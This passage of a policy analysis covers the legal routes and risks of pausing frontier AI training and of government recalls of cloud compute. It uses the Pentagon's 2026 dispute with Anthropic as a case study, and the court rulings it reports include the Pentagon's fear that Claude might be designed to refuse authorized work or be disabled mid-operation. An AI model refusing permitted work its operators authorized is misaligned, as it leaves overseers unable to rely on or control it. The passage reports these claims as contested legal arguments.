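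The antitrust risk depends on how the companies organize the pause. A developer that stops on its own has made no agreement, so it faces little risk. A contract between developers is the riskiest arrangement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Separate clauses in cloud contracts would probably carry a similar level of risk to the auditor contracts, unless the developers had agreed among themselves to ask for them. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition.

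A September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim may fail, but it shows that companies can be sued before anyone announces a formal pause.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside the administration, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the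 Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Others thought the companies could cooperate without an antitrust exemption. Miller, a lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The argument is more persuasive for sharing test results than for stopping production. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC promise in guidance to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

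Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. An outside-customer minimum would have the same advantage if Congress imposed it.

### The defense under section 708

The Defense Production Act already contains a narrower form of protection. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision, and it doesn't expire with Title I. The procedure has four main parts:

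1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it.
2. The official brings the companies together to negotiate, under rules that require advance notice, a government chair and a transcript.
3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the chair of the FTC, finds that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding.

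An agreement can last five years before it needs renewal, and the Attorney General can end it sooner. Companies that follow it have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, but they must prove they kept to its terms. They lose the defense if their purpose was to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also provides a defense against some breach-of-contract claims when the main cause of the breach was carrying out the agreement during an emergency. This defense could protect a cloud provider that stopped a tenant's training run.

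The government has mostly used section 708 to increase or coordinate supply. Shipping companies have long-standing agreements to provide cargo ships and tankers for military emergencies. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies for the pandemic. That agreement took effect in August, about three months after the first public meeting in May, so a pause that had to start within days would need an agreement already in place. In 2025, the Energy Department began using section 708 to organize companies that supply nuclear fuel.

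An agreement to share accelerators for incident response would fit this pattern well. A pause is harder to fit, because the companies would be agreeing to do less. The government could argue that the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that stopping work on a model that can break into power companies would help protect them. No court has ruled on that argument. The immediate obstacle is political, because the administration that called an exemption "moat-digging" would have to certify that the agreement was necessary. Section 708's legal protection also doesn't extend to European competition law, and a developer could refuse to join because the agreements are voluntary.

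### Chips beyond the reach of a pause

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI rely mainly on their own or their parent companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 52% of the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025. A clause in a cloud contract wouldn't stop their training, because each company would be enforcing it against itself. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by applying the same legal duties to companies that supply their own compute. An outside auditor would then have to check that these companies complied.

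Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to inspecting data centers or restricting what happens in them. Limits built into the chips would be harder to evade, but the group rated that technology's readiness as low in 2025.

A newcomer could also rent a large cluster during a pause, using compute the five developers don't use. Providers could prevent this by applying the same limit to every customer. That would become harder as developers learned to train capable models on fewer chips. Barnett and colleagues warn that unmonitored compute is dangerous if research on better methods continues.

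An American cloud company can shut down machines it runs in other countries, but it has no control over Chinese data centers. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American developers were about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It also estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models and methods to learn from. The group favors slowing down, but its estimate leaves a large margin for error for a 90-day pause and none for a year-long one.

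The group also replies that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China the same capabilities soon afterward. A pause could lengthen the American lead if companies used it to improve their security. The United States could also end the pause if China came close to overtaking it.

### Unequal effects on developers

The same rule can affect developers very differently. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. A 70% minimum for serving customers would have cut Anthropic's share for all other work by more than half, and OpenAI's by two-fifths. Meta offers many of its AI features inside its own apps, so lawmakers would have to specify whether the people using them count as outside customers.

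The timing of a pause would also favor some developers over others. A developer that had just finished training its best model could sell it throughout the pause, while a rival halfway through a run would have nothing new to offer, though it could later restart from a checkpoint. A government could phase in a minimum share over several months to give companies time to find customers, but it couldn't phase in a pause that followed a failed test.

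### Releasing the idle compute

A pause could end with a burst of progress. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers might keep improving their methods on small models, then apply them all at once when they regained their large clusters. They would also have more chips by then. A developer whose compute triples every year would have about 31% more after 90 days and three times as much after a year. The AI Futures Project calls such unused potential "dry tinder." It considers this a smaller problem for a domestic pause, which could last only about a year, than for an international one, which might last for decades.

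Alaga and Schuett's answer is to restrict both research on new capabilities and the release of models during the pause. Compute rules could also return the chips gradually. If the government lowered the outside-customer minimum from 100% by five percentage points a month, the developer with the 100,000-accelerator cluster would get back 5,000 accelerators for training and research each month. Auditors could test the developer's newest models before each step, and the government could stop lowering the minimum if a model failed.

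## How could a power to recall compute be abused, and what would limit it?

A government that can take compute from a company to help hospitals could also take it to punish that company or help a competitor. The closest real case is the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then excluded the company from military work as a security risk. Two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about the exclusion, partly because the two laws used to justify it defined the risk differently. A recall law with a narrow definition, an outside certifier and a fixed end date would prevent much of this abuse and might delay a recall by only a few hours. Courts also need to review recalls, but an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer than a 14-day recall.

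### Five dangers

Suppose an agency needs 20,000 accelerators for hospitals, and several cloud providers could supply them. It could choose the provider that hosts a developer it dislikes, and specify a type of chip that only this developer's cluster has. If the chips were running frontier inference, the developer would lose a net $343 million and probably have no claim against anyone. The developer would struggle to prove a bad motive, because the hospitals really would need the chips.

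An order recalling one developer's compute would also help its rivals, which would keep all of theirs. A rival would gain even more if the agency used the recalled chips to run that rival's model.

Officials may be tempted to call something an emergency because doing so gives them more power. For example, an agency that had failed to reserve enough chips might call its own shortage an emergency. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that an emergency law allowing the President to regulate imports didn't authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three justices, found that emergency laws are not exempt from the rule that Congress must clearly authorize vast powers, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026).

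A temporary measure can also become permanent through renewals. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since it was declared in 1979. A caller that could order one 14-day recall after another could keep the chips indefinitely.

The people who depend on the chips may have no say in a recall. A hospital whose records system stops working can't bargain with the agency that ordered the recall, and may not know which data center runs its software.

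### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to permit "all lawful uses" for a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both had always been in its terms for the Pentagon, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while those two restrictions were in force.

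On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

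Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

This ban on commercial dealings threatened Anthropic's compute because Amazon and Google, which supplied it, are major Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Anthropic couldn't operate without that compute. A government could therefore cut a developer off from its chips by threatening its suppliers, without using a recall law. The Pentagon later conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban, but it hadn't withdrawn the ban by late August.

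Federal employees who used Claude lost access to it within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. The staff had received no warning, and might have done this earlier if they had.

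The day after the designation, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, much like Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that if the limits were comparable, the government was punishing one company for terms it accepted from a competitor. They also noted that the published wording might let the Pentagon change OpenAI's limits at will, which would be a real difference between the two contracts.

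### What the Act could have required

The Pentagon never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court ruled on its threat to use the Act. The Pentagon's best argument would have been that it wanted the same Claude on different terms. The California court found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically. This would have helped the Pentagon's argument, since removing the restrictions wouldn't have changed the model.

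Anthropic would also have struggled to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI. As Rozenshtein notes, President Biden had already used another part of the Act to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. That was a much milder demand, since a company can report on a model without changing it or selling it to anyone.

An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. The government could have pointed out that the Defense Production Act defines services to include developing a critical technology. But when the FBI asked courts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one judge refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The government would have had a stronger case under the Act, which does grant some power to compel companies. It would still have faced the unsettled First Amendment question of whether a company's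 choices in training a model are a form of speech.

A threat can work even if the order behind it would fail in court. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so the legal researcher Charlie Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take days to get. Rozenshtein concluded that Hegseth needed only a credible threat. A threat to recall compute would be even more credible, because ordering standard machines from a cloud provider doesn't depend on the contested readings of the Act.

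### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth based the formal designation on section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim about section 3252 and the public orders. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation,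 Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here."

Section 3252 also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin saw nothing in the record about what alternatives the Pentagon had considered. One alternative was to buy AI from another company, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do.

On September 25 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon couldn't use an old version of Claude forever and that Anthropic shaped how each new version behaved. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic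 a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon had also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this episode was a misunderstanding.

This is the government's best argument, because an army reasonably wants to know that its software will work. But Anthropic had told the Pentagon what its restrictions were. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

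Much of the courts' disagreement came from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person." The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition. The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

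CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government can now treat open contract terms as a security risk. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson raised the same concern. The ruling could discourage companies from signing recall contracts. The draft contract limits how long the government may keep the chips and what it may use them for, and a cloud provider that enforced those limits might fear a similar designation.

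The parties did not settle, and both rulings remained in effect in the fall, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems under the 2018 law. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Forecasts about this case deserve some caution, because Endrias and Rozenshtein's March prediction that the designation wouldn't survive in court has so far been half right.

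### The June export controls

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licenses, but an October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a developer that knows Commerce can make it withdraw a model will want the department's agreement before launch.

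A government that believes a model is dangerous has good reason to act before it has written a full set of rules. But a formal licensing law would normally give developers published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information.

Anthropic kept its chips throughout, so the June action is a closer precedent for a pause than for a recall. It also shows how a customer that had built a service on one of the models could lose access without having a say in the decision.

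### Has the Defense Production Act become too broad?

Critics say that presidents have turned the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, into a general tool of economic policy. Biden used it in 2022 to increase the supply of infant formula and support the manufacture of heat pumps and solar panels. The Energy Department followed with $169 million for heat pump factories in 2023. Republicans called Biden's AI reporting rules overreach, but in 2026 a Republican administration threatened to use the Act's far stronger power to compel a company to supply its product.

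Most of the spending examples involve Title III, the part of the Act that lets the government pay companies to expand production. Overusing Title III may waste money, but it doesn't take anything from a company's other customers. A rated order under Title I does, so the objection to broad discretion applies much more strongly to Title I orders.

Defenders reply that Congress can't predict what the next emergency will require. Before 2020, few people would have listed meltblown fabric as vital to national defense. The hospital example also depends on the Act's broad definition of national defense.

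The defenders are right that the government needs discretion over which threats count as emergencies. It needs much less discretion over whose chips it takes and how long it keeps them. A law could therefore cover a wide range of emergencies while setting strict rules on the other two points.

### Safeguards and their cost in speed

The delays in the table are estimates for a recall of 20,000 accelerators by a government that has prepared in advance.

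| Safeguard | Main danger it addresses | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Stretching the word "emergency" | None for a listed event, but an unlisted one may need a new law |
| Outside certification | Punishment and favoritism | An hour or two, with someone always on duty |
| Automatic expiry | Permanent recalls | None at the start |
| Equal treatment of large holders | Punishment and favoritism | Several hours for extra handovers |
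| Compensation | Careless or punitive orders | None if payment comes afterward |
| Protected users | Harm to hospitals and other bystanders | Minutes with a register, possibly days without one |
| Prompt court review | Unlawful orders of any kind | None if the recall continues while the judge decides |
| Public reporting | Hidden favoritism and private threats | None if publication comes afterward |

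The two supply-chain laws show how much a trigger's wording matters, since the phrase "an adversary" in one protected Anthropic and "any person" in the other did not. A recall law could list broad types of emergency, such as an AI system attacking critical infrastructure, and exclude ordinary compute shortages, disputes over contract terms and anything a company has said in public. These exclusions would block the most likely abuses without requiring Congress to foresee every emergency.

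The certifier should work outside the department that wants the chips. Two other Pentagon officials formally recommended Anthropic's designation, but they relied on Michael's memo. The certifier should also approve which company the chips are taken from, because an agency can use a real emergency to punish a company. The agency could show that a recall is necessary by submitting the offers it had received from companies renting out suitable chips.

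An exception for urgency can defeat safeguards like these. The 2018 law normally requires giving a company notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but the Pentagon skipped these steps for Anthropic by claiming urgency. It gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. The appeals court held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had been able to respond later. The draft contract's provisional certificate is also an exception for urgency, so it should lapse automatically unless the full panel confirms it in time.

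The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic has no end date. A recall could instead end automatically after 14 days, but automatic expiry works only if renewal is difficult. The certifier could renew the recall once, and any further extension would require a vote of Congress. The law should also copy the draft contract's minimum gap between calls, or an agency could let one order expire and issue another the next morning.

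Recalling compute from all large developers in proportion to their holdings would make it harder to single out one company. If the five largest developers shared a recall of 20,000 accelerators in proportion to their compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI would give up about 5,700 and SpaceXAI about 2,000. Each would lose only 0.3% of its compute. A recall split this way would suit inference, but retraining a dangerous model may need one connected block. In that case, the certifier could choose a holder by lot from those with suitable clusters, and the others could share the cost.

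The provider would also have to exempt chips used by registered critical services from a recall. The law should cap the amount of exempt compute, because a register covering most of a provider's customers would leave little to recall.

The courts in Anthropic's case moved too slowly to help with a two-week recall. The appeals court took 28 days to refuse an emergency request to suspend the designation, and 200 days from the first filing to rule on the case. The California court was faster, but its preliminary order still took about two and a half weeks. A recall law could require a ruling within three days and let the caller keep using the chips while the court decides. If the judge canceled the recall on the fourth day, the holder would get its chips back ten days early.

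Judges may also hesitate to interfere in an emergency. In April the appeals court weighed the military's needs in wartime against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." A judge could easily say the same about a recall of 20,000 accelerators. The law should therefore state what the judge must decide, such as whether a listed event occurred and whether the agency could have rented chips instead.

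Anthropic saw the documents behind its designation only after it sued, and Hegseth didn't explain in his letters to Congress what less intrusive measures he had considered. A report within 30 days of each recall could name the caller, the holder and the emergency, and say what the chips were used for. Any threat to order a recall should also be disclosed, because if a company gives in to a threat, there is no order for a certifier or judge to examine. Some details of an attack might have to stay secret for longer, but the name of the company that lost its chips rarely would.

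### When must the government pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Whether this covers a displaced developer depends on what the developer owns. In the *Omnia* case, the steel customer got nothing because it had only a contract. But in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a paper mill's property and had to pay for it. During the First World War, the government had requisitioned all the power that a Niagara Falls company could generate, which diverted water that the mill had a right to use under a lease.

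A developer that leases a whole data center resembles the paper mill, while one that rents accelerators by the hour is closer to the steel customer. Many large developers have a dedicated cluster under a long cloud contract, which falls between the two, and a court could decide either way.

Even a developer that won might recover only part of its loss. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government had taken over part of a leased warehouse for a short period. The Supreme Court based compensation on the short-term rental price, taking the tenant's moving costs into account, rather than on the cheaper rate in the long lease. In the running example, this suggests compensation of $40.1 million, the short-term price of 20,000 accelerators, rather than $20.2 million. But courts usually exclude lost profits, so a developer whose chips were doing $363 million of inference would still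 bear most of the loss. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) made a partial exception for a laundry that lost its customers because the Army ran it for more than three years, but a two-week recall probably wouldn't qualify.

A pause would be less likely to require compensation, because the developer would keep its chips and could use them for other work. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building wasn't automatically a taking. A 90-day stop on training would therefore probably cost the government nothing, even if it cost the developer a great deal, so the other safeguards matter more in a pause.

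Since a claim for compensation can take years, a recall law should set its own compensation formula and require payment within weeks. The hard choice is how much the calling agency should pay. It might ignore most of the harm to the developer if it paid only the market rent, but it might hesitate while attackers were inside hospital systems if it had to cover $363 million from its own budget. As a compromise, the agency could pay the short-term rent, and a central government fund could cover any further losses the developer can prove.
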